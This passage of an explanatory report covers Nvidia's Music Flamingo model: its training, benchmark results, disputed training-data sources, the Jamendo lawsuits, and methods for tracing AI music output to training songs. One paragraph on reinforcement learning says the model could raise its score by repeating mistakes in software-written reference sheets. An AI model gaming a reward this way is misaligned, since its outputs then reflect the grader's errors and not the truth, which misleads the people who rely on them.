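The researchers then trained Music Flamingo on about 176,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, which might, for instance, work from the chords to the key before giving an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning, and Music Flamingo itself checked each step against the recording. The researchers discarded examples in which more than 30% of the steps were wrong and had the others corrected.

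The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced five answers to each question and a program scored them. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. When a question had one correct answer, the program checked for a match. For a caption, it counted how many facts, such as the genre, tempo and key, matched a reference sheet. If six out of ten matched, the caption scored 0.6, plus a point for following the required format.

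This scoring has a weakness because software also wrote the reference sheets. If that software mistakes A minor for C major, which uses the same notes, Music Flamingo earns a higher score by repeating the mistake. Music experts later found that when Music Flamingo got the key wrong, it had usually confused two keys that share the same notes. The scoring may not be the cause, since other software and people confuse such keys too.

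### How well it works

Ghosh and colleagues compared Music Flamingo with other audio-language models on a range of tests.

| Test | Music Flamingo | Best other model reported |
|---|---|---|
| Word errors in Chinese lyrics (lower is better) | 12.9% | 53.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Word errors in English lyrics (lower is better) | 19.6% | 32.7% (GPT-4o) |
| MuChoMusic, questions about music | 74.6% | 52.1% (Qwen3-Omni) |
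| MMAU-Pro, music questions | 65.6% | 64.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Music AVQA, questions about performances | 73.6% | 76.7% (Audio Flamingo 3) |
| People's ratings of captions, out of 10 | 8.3 | 6.5 (Audio Flamingo 3) |

The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct lyrics. At 19.6%, the English transcriptions contain about one error for every five words. A lyrics website could not publish them without correcting them heavily. They still reproduce most of the words, so the errors would not remove the copyright problem for publishers.

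The question-and-answer scores probably overstate Music Flamingo's ability somewhat. The researchers identified where Audio Flamingo 3 failed on tests including MuChoMusic and MMAU-Pro, then wrote training questions to address those failures. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes those tests a poor measure of how the model handles unfamiliar tasks. The comparisons also leave out most specialist programs for finding a song's key or tempo, which may be more accurate.

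An outside test, *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It used 250 multiple-choice questions about short piano passages. Music Flamingo answered 42.4% correctly from the recorded piano, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 80.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, but the wording of the questions contains clues, and other models scored between 41% and 64% without any music. Music Flamingo didn't follow instructions reliably enough for the researchers to test it without the music, so its score is not good evidence that it got its answers from the sound. The test covers only piano, though, and Music Flamingo's developers had already named piano technique as a weak point.

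Trained music experts also compared Music Flamingo with three rival models on eight songs, four in English and four in Brazilian Portuguese. The songs included ABBA's "Money, Money, Money" and Antônio Carlos Jobim's "Águas de Março". The experts judged Music Flamingo the best overall, and it reported tempo and key most consistently, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at identifying genres. The developers ran the study themselves, and eight songs are far too few to show how a model would perform across a catalogue of millions.

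Music Flamingo made a more worrying error in a further comparison of five songs, describing a drum machine and a synthesizer bass in Annika Wells's "Jim & Pam", an acoustic track with hand claps and finger snaps. A music service could not safely use such descriptions to identify who played on a record.

Readers can spot some of the model's errors without hearing the song. Its description of a Bollywood song uses the term "chromatic mediant" for the move from A♭ minor to F♯ major. That term applies to chords whose roots are a third apart, and these roots are a whole tone apart. The error might matter to a student using the model to learn harmony, though a listener would hardly care.

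UMG advertised that the model could process tracks of up to 15 minutes. In the instructions for the public version, however, Ghosh and colleagues warn that it cuts recordings off after ten minutes, although the same page later gives a limit of 20. Most pop songs are much shorter than ten minutes, but that limit would cut off the end of many classical movements.

Nvidia has since released a stronger version of Music Flamingo and several other audio models. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.6% on MuChoMusic, about one point higher than Music Flamingo's. Two more Nvidia models, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Audex, scored 48.4% and 39.6% on the recorded piano in PianoBench. UMG and Nvidia have not said which version of Music Flamingo they are extending, so the November 2025 model may already be out of date for their purposes.

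### Where the songs came from

Some press reports mistakenly described the songs in Music Flamingo's training data as UMG's. The researchers published their paper in November 2025, two months before the partnership, and did not name UMG as a supplier.

Published accounts of the dataset differ on its size and say little about its source.

| Account | Full songs | Text written about them | Source of the songs |
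|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, main text of the paper | About 3 million | 3.4 million captions and 1.8 million questions | "Diverse sources" |
| Ghosh and colleagues, list of training data | Not given | 3 million items | Not given |
| Ghosh and colleagues, project page | About 2 million | 2.1 million captions and 0.9 million questions | Not given |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Not given | Not given | YouTube |

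The project page's captions and questions total 3 million, as in the paper's list of training data, so the smaller count of 2 million songs may describe the version of the dataset that the researchers used. The 4 million figure probably comes from the paper's introduction, which mentions more than 4 million "samples". Those are pieces of text, and one song can have several.

In an ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that their experiments used "publicly available datasets and/or content licensed for research use". They did not specify which description applied to the songs in MF-Skills or name anyone who had licensed them. They added that they would not release copyrighted audio. That reduces the risk that others will copy the songs, but it doesn't show what permission the researchers had to copy them.

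Bradshaw and colleagues report more specifically that the developers created MF-Skills from YouTube recordings and released the annotations with the YouTube IDs, which identify individual videos. They mention this as background and did not set out to investigate Nvidia, but it is still the best available evidence about the source of the recordings because anyone with the list of IDs can check it.

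A song on YouTube is "publicly available" in the sense that people can listen to it for free, but its owner has not necessarily agreed to let a company copy it and train a model on it. Some people upload music under licences that allow copying, though record companies rarely do this with their hits.

MF-Skills very probably includes some of UMG's music, because researchers collected at least two million songs in more than 100 genres from YouTube, and UMG is the world's largest record company. UMG could check by using the IDs to look up each video and then identifying the recording with audio fingerprinting, much as Sony did with Udio's training data.

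UMG and Sony accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to download songs. Nvidia's researchers also got audio from YouTube but have not explained how. They may have used similar software or had some form of permission, and UMG may have given up any claims against Nvidia in their unpublished contract. If neither is the case and UMG found its recordings in Nvidia's training data, it would be in the awkward position of working with one company that may have done much the same thing for which it is suing another, although Nvidia's model describes songs and the output of Suno's can compete with them.

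The source of the audio is also unclear for one of the named datasets. The researchers list more than 15,000 hours of audio from the Million Song Dataset, to which they added their own captions. That dataset contains information about commercial songs but not the recordings, so Nvidia's researchers must have obtained the audio somewhere else.

The partnership does not seem to have changed how Nvidia's researchers find training data. In April 2026, three months after the announcement, Ghosh and colleagues reported that they had reused MF-Skills to train Audio Flamingo Next and had collected more audio from the open internet, including over 200,000 long videos. They did not describe these videos as music. They may have done much of this work before January, but they could still have left MF-Skills out.

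### What a commercial product would need

Ghosh and colleagues call Music Flamingo "fully open" in its model card, the information page published with the download, but restrict it to "non-commercial research purposes". Anyone may study it, but a streaming service could not use the public version to recommend songs to paying subscribers.

Nvidia's own licence is the easiest obstacle to remove. Because Nvidia owns the model, it could grant UMG a commercial licence while offering the public different terms. The unpublished contract may already grant one.

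Other companies' terms could be harder to deal with. According to the model card, parts of the dataset are subject to the Qwen Research License and OpenAI's terms of use, because the researchers generated text with models from Alibaba and OpenAI. Alibaba's licence requires a separate agreement for commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its output to develop competing models. Nvidia could argue that a music-analysis model doesn't compete with ChatGPT, or it could regenerate the captions with its own model.

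The training recordings are the largest obstacle to a commercial product. Nvidia's researchers said they restricted Audio Flamingo 3 to research use because of the "licensing and scope of the training data" (Goel et al.), and they gave the same reason for restricting Audio Flamingo Next. Music Flamingo starts from Audio Flamingo 3, so any restriction on the older model's data could affect a product based on the newer one. Nvidia would have to obtain commercial rights to that data, replace it or rely on fair use.

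UMG can let Nvidia run the model on its masters, but a product that displayed lyrics would also need other publishers' permission.

### What "extending" the model could involve

Building a search index of UMG's catalogue would be simpler than further training, and Nvidia's researchers have already used the method on a small scale. To prepare training conversations for Audio Flamingo 3, they converted captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the lists to find the eight clips most similar to a given clip and the eight least similar. The same technique could match songs across UMG's catalogue.

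Using the model to describe songs for search wouldn't require UMG to permit training, but mistakes in the descriptions would affect the results. If a description of an acoustic song wrongly mentioned a drum machine, people looking for acoustic music might never find the song.

For further training, UMG could provide correct lyrics, credits and perhaps the separate instrument tracks from recording sessions, which would be much more reliable than software estimates. This could reduce transcription errors and stop the model from reporting instruments that aren't in the recording.

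Adding more songs alone may not help much. Bradshaw and colleagues suspect that training only on captions and questions does not teach models to recognise details such as chord changes. They had more success with piano lessons, in which a teacher plays a passage and then explains it. A language model trained on written versions of the notes and the teachers' words, in their original order, scored 56.0%, compared with 42.8% without the lessons. Training on the same notes and words separately brought no improvement.

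That experiment used written notes, so it does not prove that a model would learn to recognise the same things from sound. But it suggests that an Abbey Road producer's explanation of a recording could be more useful to Nvidia than thousands of extra songs. If so, the artists and producers who advise on the tools would be supplying valuable training data, which strengthens the case for paying them.

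Indexing and further training would not remove what the model learned from its earlier songs. Nvidia would have to start again from a version that was never trained on them. This looks feasible because UMG holds more than three million recordings, roughly as many songs as MF-Skills contains, and Nvidia has far more computing power than it needed to train Music Flamingo. The new model might be less accurate about music that UMG doesn't own, and other publishers would still control some of the compositions. But Nvidia could then show that it had permission for the recordings, which would give "responsible AI" a concrete meaning.

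### Jamendo's lawsuits against Nvidia

Jamendo, a Belgian company owned by the Winamp Group that licenses music by independent artists, has taken Nvidia to court over training data. It sued in California on 22 June 2026, withdrew the case in October and filed a new one three days later, on 12 October, according to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026). The lawsuit concerns Audio Flamingo and Fugatto, an Nvidia model that generates sound, but does not name Music Flamingo.

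The dispute is about the MTG-Jamendo Dataset, which Jamendo and researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona created around 2019. It contains over 55,000 full tracks, tagged by genre, instrument and mood. The artists had released their tracks under Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work on stated conditions. Music Business Worldwide reported that the dataset's own terms allow only non-commercial research unless Jamendo agrees otherwise in writing.

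Jamendo can cite Nvidia's own work as evidence. *Audio Flamingo* (Kong, Goel and colleagues, 2024) lists MTG-Jamendo among the datasets used to train the model to classify music, so Nvidia can hardly deny using it for that model. Nvidia can argue that its employees were doing research, which they published. Jamendo answers that a company training its own AI models is acting commercially. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the court may have to decide which matters under the licence.

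Jamendo makes two claims for copyright infringement, two for breach of contract, and one each for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The original case relied mainly on copyright in the dataset as a compilation. US law does not protect facts, but it can protect an original way of selecting and arranging them. Nvidia may reply that labelling a song "rock" or "guitar" takes too little creativity to be protected. In the new case, Jamendo also claims copyright in its larger database and in tracks for which it holds exclusive commercial rights. It registered the database on 10 July, after the first lawsuit began, which may be why it filed a new one.

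Jamendo wants at least €17.8 million, or about €320 for each track in the dataset, plus an injunction and the destruction of copies. Alternatively, it seeks statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work without proof of loss. That claim may yield little, because US law generally bars statutory damages when the infringement began before registration, and Jamendo registered the dataset in June 2026, more than two years after the Audio Flamingo paper. The law also counts a compilation as a single work for this purpose. Jamendo will probably have to prove what it lost or what Nvidia gained.

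Nvidia had not responded to the new lawsuit by 17 October 2026, according to PayAuthors. Jamendo had sent it invoices in September 2025, four months before Nvidia promised to respect copyright. Nvidia refused to pay them and denied that the companies had ever had a contract. This denial may defeat the contract claims, but if Nvidia never accepted the dataset's licence, it may struggle to rely on that licence as permission to copy.

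In Belgium, Jamendo is pursuing a related claim for about €16 million against Nvidia's local subsidiary. On 11 June 2026, a court in Ghent rejected Nvidia's procedural objections and confirmed that it could hear the case. The court has scheduled oral arguments for 24 June 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether Nvidia owes anything.

It is unclear whether any of this affects Music Flamingo. Goel and colleagues do not list MTG-Jamendo among the training data for Audio Flamingo 3, and Ghosh and colleagues do not list it for Music Flamingo. But the Audio Flamingo 3 training data includes AudioSkills-XL, a dataset with material from Audio Flamingo 2, and Goel and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper for its sources. Some Jamendo tracks could have reached Music Flamingo that way.

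The Jamendo case matters to the partnership even if Music Flamingo was not trained on the data at issue. Goel and colleagues state that they trained Audio Flamingo 3 on "only open-source audio data". According to Jamendo, Nvidia used a similar phrase about the data in the lawsuit, although people could download that data only on certain conditions. The label "open source" is therefore not enough to assess Nvidia's assurances about music without the licence itself.

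### Whether a later licence would repair the earlier training

A licence that UMG grants in 2026 would not by itself make copying in 2025 lawful, because licences usually permit future uses. A rightsholder can agree to drop its claims over past copying, as UMG did when it settled with Udio. UMG could do the same for Nvidia, possibly without making it public.

UMG can give up only its own claims. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), a US appeals court ruled that one co-owner of a song could not eliminate another's claim for past infringement by backdating an agreement. UMG has even less power over a song it does not own. If Music Flamingo was trained on an independent singer's record, a contract between UMG and Nvidia would not compensate the singer or take away the singer's right to sue.

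If Nvidia wins on fair use, the law won't require it to fix the earlier training. The promise to artists would still look weak, since most people would expect the developer of a "responsible" model to ask permission first.

### What Nvidia would have to disclose

Rightsholders could settle much of the question about ownership by searching the YouTube IDs in MF-Skills for their own songs, though videos disappear and one song may appear under many IDs. Nvidia would still have to explain how it obtained the audio and what permission it had. It would also have to say which version of the model it is developing with UMG and whether that version was trained on MF-Skills.

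European law might require some disclosure. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, companies name their large public datasets, report whether they have commercial licences from rightsholders, and list the internet domains they collected the most material from, but not individual works. For MF-Skills, the entry might be just "youtube.com", which would confirm the source without telling any artist whether Nvidia had used their songs.

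Nvidia may not have to publish even that much for Music Flamingo. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it requires the summary only for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. A commercial product would lose the research exemption, but Nvidia could still argue that a model for analysing music is too specialised for the requirement to apply. However, Music Flamingo contains a general language model that can answer questions on many subjects.

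Without waiting for regulators to decide, Nvidia could publish a list of the songs' owners and the permission it had from each, leaving out the prices. If it had no permission for most of the songs, it could say so and defend the training as fair use, as it has done with books.

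## Whether AI output can be traced to the music behind it

A full list of Music Flamingo's training songs would show whose music Nvidia used, but not how much any song contributed to a particular output. Software can already recognise a copied recording, and a remix app can log which song a user picked. It is much harder to estimate which of a million training songs shaped a new song, and the published methods are not yet accurate enough to set an individual artist's pay.

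### Four meanings of attribution

UMG and Nvidia promised attribution but did not define it, and people in the music business use the word for at least four different tasks.

| Task | Example | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a song that a tool recommends or describes | An app names the singer and songwriters of a track it suggests | Catalogue records |
| Detecting a known recording inside a new file | An uploaded video contains ten seconds of an ABBA record | Audio fingerprinting |
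| Finding stylistic likeness | An AI song resembles the work of a particular jazz pianist | Comparing learned embeddings |
| Estimating training influence | An AI song would have been less likely if the developer had left out a certain record | Influence functions or unlearning |

Crediting is the most important task for Music Flamingo because the model writes text about a song the service already has on file. The credits should come from UMG's records rather than the model, which has described instruments that were not in the recording.

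Fingerprinting and embeddings compare sounds, so a service could use them on the song that Music Flamingo describes but not on the description. Training influence methods also work on text, because they need only the probability that the model gives to its output, and researchers have already used them on large language models. But the results might not help musicians much. If Music Flamingo calls a voice "bright and breathy", the search might lead to a training caption that another AI model wrote about a singer who had nothing to do with the wording.

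The incubator's tools could need all four if they generate audio.

### Recognising a recording by its fingerprint

A typical fingerprinting program measures how strong each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the loudest peaks. It then pairs nearby peaks and turns each pair into a short code containing the two frequencies and the time between them. A four-minute song produces thousands of codes, which the program stores with their positions in the song.

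To identify an unknown file, the program computes its codes and looks them up. A few codes will match unrelated songs by chance. In a true match, many codes line up with the same time offset. For example, the audio from 12 seconds into a video onwards might match a recording from 65 seconds onwards.

YouTube's Content ID uses fingerprinting to find music in uploaded videos and sends the advertising revenue to the music's owners. According to *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, since revised), it measures a song's contribution by how long the song plays. The paper notes that the system has been criticized for false matches but is still the industry standard.

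Fingerprinting worked for Sony in its case against Udio because the training data contained the actual recordings. It usually fails on AI output because a generated song has different spectral peaks from an existing recording, even if it follows the same melody.

### Comparing songs by learned embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a clip. Clips the network treats as similar get similar lists. To find the songs most like an AI song, a program computes embeddings for the AI song and for every song in a catalogue. It then ranks the catalogue by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

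Networks measure similarity differently depending on how they were trained. One may group songs by the sound of the instruments and another by melody, so the two can produce different results for the same song.

In *TrueMuse* (October 2026), Yu and Liu tested such searches on songs whose sources they knew. They trained three music generators a little further, each time on a few clips of one melody, instrument, musician or genre, which produced 648 models and over 95,000 samples. They then hid the correct clips among 228,000 unrelated ones and checked how many appeared in the top ten results.

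| What the clips had in common | Share of correct clips in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Instrument | 46.5% |
| Musician | 30.5% |
| Melody | 23.9% |
| Genre | 10.1% |

Finding three in ten of a musician's clips among 228,000 others is far better than chance. But Yu and Liu made the task easier than it would be in practice, because each model's final training used only a handful of clips, while a commercial generator learns from millions of songs. When they raised the number of clips from three to six, the average score of an improved version of the search fell from 30.9% to 21.0%.

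Embeddings can also miss outright copies. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, compared several detectors on 32 confirmed cases in which a generated instrument part reproduced a training recording. CLAP, a general-purpose embedding, found only one. Their own model, musicDNA, designed to recognise the same piece in different versions, found 29 but also raised 30 false alarms. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the Seoul company behind musicDNA, and three of them judged the matches by ear, so an outside test would be more convincing.

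A high similarity score doesn't prove copying in the legal sense either. Musicologize, a website about music copyright, points out that such a score doesn't account for which elements of a song copyright protects.

### Logging the songs a tool uses

Tracing is much easier on remix platforms because the user chooses the source song. The platform records the song's identifier, the part used and perhaps how often people play the result, and can then pay the owners in proportion. This method suits Hook, as well as Spotify's planned tool for covers and remixes, so UMG could divide income from those products without estimating how much each song influenced the output.

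Some researchers want to build song generators that record their sources as they generate. Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Attribution-by-design*, arguing that current ways of tracing training data give only uncertain estimates. *From Generation to Attribution*, by some of the Neutune researchers, describes an earlier design that divides music into "blocks" and logs a payment event whenever the software uses one.

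A log shows that the software loaded a recording, but not that the recording affected the result. Kim and colleagues tested this with Neutune's generator, MixAudio, and found that the logged inputs did shape the music. MixAudio takes no text. It creates an instrument part from a short recording that sets the timbre and, optionally, an existing mix that sets the harmony. When the researchers replaced the short recording, the new part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and the harmony barely changed. When they replaced the mix, the harmony followed the new mix and the timbre stayed much the same.

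MixAudio can still reproduce a training song that the user never chose. Kim and colleagues searched the training data for matches to 994 generated parts and found one part that copied a recording whose owner was missing from the log. They ran the generator eight more times with the same inputs, and it copied the recording every time. They checked only the closest matches for melodic instruments, so they may have missed other copies.

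The log also leaves out everyone whose music was used to train MixAudio. Neutune licensed its training data, so it can pay the owners under a separate agreement. Suno users mostly type a description, so there is usually no source song to log.

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution tries to measure how much less likely a model would have been to produce an output if the developer had left one song out of the training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that song. Doing this for each of a million songs would mean training a million models.

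An influence function estimates the answer from the model that already exists. Deng and colleagues give the formula as

influence of song *m* on output *x* ≈ −∇f(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*m*)

A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each term in the formula describes what happens when they change slightly:

- ∇ℓ(*m*) is how the model's error on the training song changes.
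- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average error over all training songs curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows for the fact that one song can hardly move a weight that the other songs hold firmly in place.
- ∇f(*x*) is how the log-likelihood of the output changes, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces error.

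Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it makes the output more likely (a gradient of 2) and reduces the error on song A (a gradient of −3). If H is 10, song A's influence is −(2 × −3) ÷ 10, or 0.6. If the gradient for song B is +1, its influence is −0.2, which means that training on it made the output slightly less likely.

For a model with 400 million weights, H would have 160 quadrillion entries, so methods such as TRAK and LoGra use compressed approximations.

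Deng and colleagues tested both methods on models that generate notes instead of audio. They removed random groups of training pieces, retrained the model and checked whether the influence scores ranked the groups in the right order. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.

| Method | Classical piano, 5,000 training pieces | Pop melodies and chords, 28,000 training pieces |
|---|---|---|
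| LoGra | 0.354 | 0.410 |
| TRAK | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| Best of three similarity measures | Not tested | 0.068 |

The influence scores are clearly better than similarity, but a rank correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the rankings. Other methods do worse. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) reports a score of 0.318 for TRAK on the same kind of piano model, and between 0.089 and 0.149 for three simpler methods.

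People who listened to pairs of pieces agreed that the most influential training pieces tended to sound like the output. Deng and colleagues also found "hidden influencers", pieces that sounded different from the output but had high influence scores. When they removed these pieces and retrained the model, it became noticeably worse at predicting the output. A royalty based on how similar songs sound would pay nothing to the owners of such pieces.

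Han, Liu and colleagues found another problem with audio models in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (November 2026). They further trained four music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments from MTG-Jamendo, the dataset in Jamendo's lawsuit against Nvidia, and some segments scored highly for almost any output. The part of the scores common to all outputs made up between 1.4% and 65% of the variation, depending on the method and model, compared with 0.2% by chance. If a platform paid by these scores, the owners of those segments would collect money whatever users generated.

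Those payments may still be deserved. When Han and colleagues retrained the models without the 3,000 segments that had the highest common scores, the models became worse at producing all the outputs than when they were retrained without 3,000 random segments. The songs seem to help the model in general. A platform could pay their owners a standing fee and reserve per-song royalties for the part of the score specific to each output.

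### Tracing a song by making the model forget it

Sony AI, a research division of the Sony Group, has used a different method called unlearning. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, trained a generator on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours of music. To save time, they made the model forget the output instead of the training songs:

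1. The model generates a track.
2. The researchers adjust the weights so that the model gets worse at producing that track, with a penalty that protects what it has learned about other music.
3. They measure the model's error on every training track again.
4. The tracks on which the error rose most get the highest influence scores.

The score is L(*m*, after forgetting *x*) − L(*m*, before), where L is the model's error on training song *m* and *x* is the output. The method assumes that influence works in both directions, so if forgetting the output increases the model's error on a song, then leaving that song out of training would have made the output less likely.

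Choi and colleagues chose their settings by making the model forget 40 of its training tracks, one at a time. A good method should rank the forgotten track as the one most affected. With the best settings, the forgotten track's average rank was 1.0. When they did not correct for the silence that fills out short tracks, it was about 6,616. Such an error could have cost musicians royalties without anyone noticing, because the software would still have produced a ranking.

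This check shows the method can recognise an exact copy, but most AI songs draw a little from many sources. To test that harder case, the researchers generated 16 two-minute tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56, so the methods often disagreed. Nobody could tell which was right, because that would have required retraining the model without the songs in question.

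*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) refines the method and criticises earlier versions for relying on approximations and sensitive settings.

Press coverage made the Sony research sound more advanced than it was. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the technology could identify an AI song as 30% Beatles and 10% Queen. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) pointed out that the method scores individual tracks and does not produce percentages for artists. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* wrote that unlearning can trace influences "even when nothing sounds alike". The 16 generated tracks could not confirm this claim, though it may be true.

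Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* suggests that the research could help when a model trained on unlicensed music generates a song. But unlearning requires the model's weights and its training tracks. A developer who trained without permission would be unlikely to volunteer these, though a court could order the developer to hand them over.

Tracing output this way is also expensive. Scoring all the training tracks for one output took eight Nvidia H100 processors about five hours, which Complete Music Update priced at about $250. If Suno's users make seven million tracks a day, as its critics say, tracing them all would cost $1.75 billion a day, even with Sony's fairly small training set. A platform would have to trace only a small sample of its output or find a much cheaper method.

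### Dividing €1,000 among three songs

Suppose a platform has €1,000 to divide among the owners of songs A, B and C. An equal split gives each owner about €333. If the platform lets people remix the songs and divides the money by use, and its logs show 600 uses of A, 300 of B and 100 of C, the owners get €600, €300 and €100.

Now suppose the platform generates new songs and has no source tracks to log. Retraining would show that the true influence of A, B and C is in the ratio 5:3:2, but the platform has only estimates. The last column shows how much of the €1,000 goes to the wrong owners.

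| Rule | Song A | Song B | Song C | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True influence, 5:3:2 | €500 | €300 | €200 | €0 |
| Equal split | €333 | €333 | €333 | €167 |
| Scores one point too low for A and too high for B, 4:4:2 | €400 | €400 | €200 | €100 |
| Scores two points too high for C, 5:3:4 | €417 | €250 | €333 | €133 |
| Right order but wrong scale, 100:10:1 | €901 | €90 | €9 | €401 |

An error of one point costs the owner of A a fifth of their income and gives the owner of B a third more. The resulting split is still fairer than an equal one. If such errors are random, averaging over 100 outputs would reduce the typical error to a tenth, or about €10. Averaging would not reduce the extra two points for C if C is one of the songs that score highly for every output.

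The last row is the worst, even though the method ranks the songs correctly. This can happen in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, found that two attribution methods can rank creators similarly while their scores differ by orders of magnitude. Researchers usually report rank correlation, but a high correlation is not enough to show that payments based on a method would be correct.

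The platform must also decide how many songs' rights holders to pay for each output. Deng and colleagues simulated this with 28,000 pop excerpts and 500 generated pieces. The top 1% of excerpts received 59.6% of the money when only the most influential excerpt for each piece earned any, but 2.6% when the top 500 shared it equally. Because the influence scores were the same in both cases, much of an artist's income would depend on a commercial choice that can't be settled by any attribution method.

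### What attribution companies sell

Several companies already offer to trace AI music. On 10 June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy one of them, Sureel AI. According to Warner, Sureel creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into component parts, and then traces how AI models use them. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI, the attribution startup* describes the technology as covering training and generation.

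The Swedish rights society STIM had already named Sureel as the preferred attribution provider for a collective AI licence, and the beat marketplace BeatStars used it to block unauthorised training, according to Youbeat's *The Labels Struck the AI Deals* (2026). Sureel will continue to serve other companies, but UMG might reasonably hesitate to let a rival's subsidiary decide how much its artists earn, however accurate the software is.

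Musical AI and Soundverse also promise to track influence inside a model, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide offer a simpler method that divides income by each owner's share of the training data. This method ignores what users generate, but anyone with the list of training songs can check it.

SoundPatrol, which has worked with UMG and Sony Music since 2025, uses what it calls neural fingerprinting to find AI songs that copy or imitate existing music. That could help a label enforce its rights, but an AI song's resemblance to existing music does not measure how much training on that music influenced it.

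Yu and Liu, Han and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested academic methods, not these companies' products, so their results can't show whether Sureel or Musical AI does better. A contract with STIM or a purchase by Warner is evidence of commercial confidence, not of accuracy. Complete Music Update reported considerable debate over whether tools without access to a model's own data can identify its sources at all or are just "smoke and mirrors".

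### Whether influence can be priced

Supporters of attribution-based pay argue that a flat fee doesn't depend on how useful a song turns out to be or how much the AI company later earns. A royalty would grow with the company's revenue. It would also reward niche musicians whose songs a model needs for variety, and who might otherwise stop licensing their work.

The measurement does not have to be perfect. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that markets already operate with "samples, proxies, reporting thresholds, and negotiated rules". A radio royalty based on a sample of broadcasts is never exactly right for any one songwriter, but songwriters accept it because sampling is cheap and not obviously biased. AI platforms could also score a sample of outputs, as long as the scores were not biased.

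Sceptics argue that a song may have no definite amount of influence to measure. A source in Water & Music's *The music AI attribution problem* (2023) said that revenue from a model with ten producers is easy to split ten ways, but "Billion-parameter model? Forget it." The number of parameters matters less than the number of songs that teach the model the same thing. If two records contain almost the same guitar style, removing either one from the training data changes nothing, because the model can learn the style from the other. Measured this way, each record has zero influence, even though removing both would make the style disappear.

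The Shapley value is a mathematical answer to this. It averages a song's contribution over every possible order of adding songs to the training data, which would give each guitarist half the credit. But calculating it requires retraining many more models or making further approximations. Choosing it over the leave-one-out measure is also a decision about fairness. Han and colleagues note that even the measured effect of removing a single piece can vary from one retraining to the next.

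Zhang and colleagues take a middle position, modelling a platform that can pay each creator a fixed fee, a royalty or a mixture. If the aim is to match pay to contribution, the best royalty rate in their model is the informativeness of the attribution score divided by the creator's risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1. Informativeness is how much the true contribution tends to rise when the score rises by one unit. It is 0.5 if random error varies as much as the true contributions do. A creator with a risk aversion of 2 should then get a royalty rate of 0.25 and a fixed fee for the rest. If the scores are pure noise, the creator should get only the fixed fee.

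The researchers then tested current attribution methods by repeatedly retraining an audio generator, each time without one creator's whole catalogue. For nearly all of the 22 catalogues, the methods were too noisy to justify a royalty. For six creators, higher scores from one method, EKFAC, went with smaller contributions. The same was true of another method, D-TRAK, for three creators. Tests of models that write notes, using 100 catalogues, led to the same conclusion.

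This result deserves extra weight because *Computational Copyright*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, called influence-based royalties feasible. The two findings are compatible because influence scores are informative enough for research, and perhaps for dividing money among large groups of songs, but not for setting most individual creators' royalties. For now, fixed fees for training and usage logs for remixes look like the better choice.

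Someone must still set the fixed fee, and a famous singer can bargain for more than an unknown one whose records may be just as useful for training the model. If attribution worked, it would help the unknown singer most.

### A test that could decide it

The best test would measure how many euros in royalties an attribution company assigns to the wrong artists or labels. An independent group would train a generator on music from, say, 20 artists or labels, then retrain it without each catalogue in turn, repeating each retraining from several random starting points. The attribution companies would receive the original model and its outputs but not the retrained models. Each company would divide a hypothetical royalty pool, and the testers would compare its payments with those implied by the retraining results.

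The repeated runs would test the sceptics' claim. If the payments calculated from the retrained models varied widely with the random starting point, there would be no stable influence to pay for, and better software wouldn't help. If the payments were consistent across runs but didn't match those calculated by Sureel or Musical AI, the influence would be real but the companies could not yet measure it.

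To be justified, attribution-based pay would have to misdirect clearly less money than a split by share of the training data, and save artists more than the scoring costs. Testers should include some catalogues that closely resemble each other, since two interchangeable guitarists are the hardest case. They should also agree in advance how to treat negative scores and shared influence, or each company could choose the rule that suits its product.

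UMG and Nvidia are unusually well placed to run such a test. UMG has catalogues by thousands of artists and could license a small part of them, and Nvidia has the processors to train a model repeatedly. They could start with a small generator, though they would need to check a good result on a larger one. Publishing the results would do more for the promise to "ensure attribution" than another statement of principle, even if they showed that nobody can yet trace output to the music behind it.

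## Whose consent counts and who gets paid

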